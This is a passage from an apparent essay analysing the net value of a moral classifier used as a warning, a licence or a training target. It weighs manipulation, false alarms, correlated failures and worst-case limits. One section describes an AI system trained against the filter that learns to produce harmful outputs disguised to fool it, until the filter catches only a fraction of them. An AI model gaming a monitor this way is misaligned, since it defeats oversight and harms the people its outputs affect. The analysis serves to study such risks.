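| Licence to act | People deciding alone | 12,020 − 16,000a | −3,980 | 0.75 |

Used as an added warning, the filter catches some of the 70% of wrongful actions that the human check misses. This is worth 14,000 × (0.9 − 0.8a), minus 980 for false alarms. The result is positive for every value of a if the filter and the staff make their mistakes independently and the staff stay as careful as before. But the staff could easily become less careful when the filter has approved an action. If every wrongdoer manipulates and the staff catch less than about 27.7% of the wrongful actions the filter has approved, instead of 30%, the company would be better off without the warnings.

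Staff may also trust the filter too little. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers could use market prices to guide their decisions. Suspicion that someone was manipulating the market led them to choose worse policies, even when nobody was. If the company's staff ignored half the warnings at random, the filter's gain would halve, even without manipulation.

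In the licence role, we assume that 50 of the 200 wrongdoers would decide against acting if there were no filter, but go ahead if it approves. Without the filter, there are 150 wrongful actions. With it, there are 20 if nobody manipulates it and 180 if everyone does. This role is closest to asking a chatbot for moral advice, although many users would ignore a verdict they disliked, so the filter would prevent fewer of the wrongful actions it catches.

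The calculation is different when the classifier is used as a training target, because training changes how many outputs are wrongful. Suppose an AI system produces the 10,000 actions, and only 2 of the 200 wrongful ones are disguised by descriptions that fool the filter. Developers discard what the filter flags and train the system to produce more of what remains, in the same proportions. After three rounds, wrongful outputs have fallen from 2% to about 0.02%, a large improvement. But disguised ones have risen from 1% to 88% of wrongful outputs, so the filter now catches only about a fifth of the wrongful outputs.

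Training the system to get the highest possible score could make it produce one disguised harmful output every time. All 10,000 actions would then be wrongful, and the harm would rise from 20,000 to 1,000,000. A formula that fixes the number of wrongful actions at 200 can't represent this.

### When the average is misleading

The formula treats all wrongful actions as equally harmful, but people with the most to gain have the strongest reason to manipulate, and their actions may do the most harm. Suppose 190 of the wrongful actions each do harm of 50 and the other 10 each do harm of 1,050, so the average is still 100. If only the people behind those 10 actions manipulate, then a, the share of wrongful actions that are manipulated, is 0.05. The formula then gives a net value of 16,220, but the true value is 8,620. The formula gives the right answer if a is instead the share of harm that comes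 from manipulated cases, which is 52.5%.

Manipulation can also create false alarms. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues studied, the adversary can't alter innocent messages. In practice, someone might describe a rival's harmless conduct in damning terms, or copy honest people's phrases until the developer retrains the filter to flag those phrases. When a is 0.5, the filter beats the human check by 3,020, so 1,510 provoked false alarms, at 2 each, would cancel the gain. If a false alarm counted for 20 instead of 2, perhaps because it led to a suspension, the filter's 490 false alarms would make it worse than the human check even without manipulation.

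The filter is less valuable as an added warning when it makes the same errors as other safeguards. Suppose the staff would have caught every disguised wrong that the filter catches, and the filter catches every plain wrong that the staff catch. The net gain then falls from 11,620 − 11,200a to 11,020 − 12,000a, which is negative when a is above about 0.92. Neither the filter's catch rate nor the staff's has changed.

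Shared errors also make failures happen together. Suppose ten companies use filters that each have a 10% chance, in any year, of a leak that raises a from 0.05 to 0.95. Each company's average gain over the human check is 8,780 a year. If the filters are independent, about one company a year has a leak, and investigators could probably help it. If all ten use the same filter, one leak affects all of them. Each company's average gain is the same, but investigators may be unable to help all ten.

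An average is a reasonable guide when the harms are numerous and repairable, since gains in some cases can offset losses in others, but not when one mistake could kill someone. Suppose one of the 200 wrongful actions would poison a town's water. The company might first require that such an action have at most a 1% chance of getting through, even when the person responsible knows the filter's weaknesses. The filter falls far short of this requirement, because it has a 10% chance of approving a plain description and a 90% chance of approving a disguised one. The human check fails too. The company needs another safeguard, such as a valve that two engineers have to unlock. It can then use the net-value calculation to choose among the arrangements that meet the limit.

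Applying a worst-case limit to every use would be a mistake because it would rule out the filter even for sorting old letters, where a person can correct any error later.

### The objection that moral costs have no price

One objection to giving a betrayal a value of 100 and a false accusation a loss of 2 is that nobody knows the right numbers. The radiotherapy paper says the same of medicine, where the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one usually can't be measured. Vickers and colleagues recommend a test if it is the best option across the whole range of reasonable preferences. In the same way, when half of the wrongdoers manipulate, people who disagree about whether a catch is worth 10 false alarms or 80 can still agree on the filter, because both numbers fall between 4.9 and 93.

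Sometimes the company can judge the filter without deciding how many false alarms an extra catch is worth. When a is above 0.75, the filter catches fewer wrongful actions than the human check it replaced and makes more false alarms, so it is worse however the company weighs the two. When a is zero, it catches 120 more wrongful actions and makes 490 false alarms. The company can then ask whether it would accept about four false alarms for each extra catch, which is easier to discuss than what value to put on a betrayal. It can't avoid the trade-off by refusing to answer, because any threshold it chooses will produce some number of misses and false alarms.

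A deeper version of the objection is that some harms should not be traded against each other even if we could measure them. The medical comparison is weakest here, because the patient who risks an unnecessary biopsy is the same person who might have an undetected cancer, and can say which worries them more. When a moral classifier raises a false alarm, an innocent person suffers for somebody else's protection. If most of the 490 false alarms fall on the same small group of employees, the total is still 980, but those employees have a complaint that the total does not reflect. Before adding anything up, the company should therefore count misses and false alarms separately for each group and decide which treatment nobody should have to accept.
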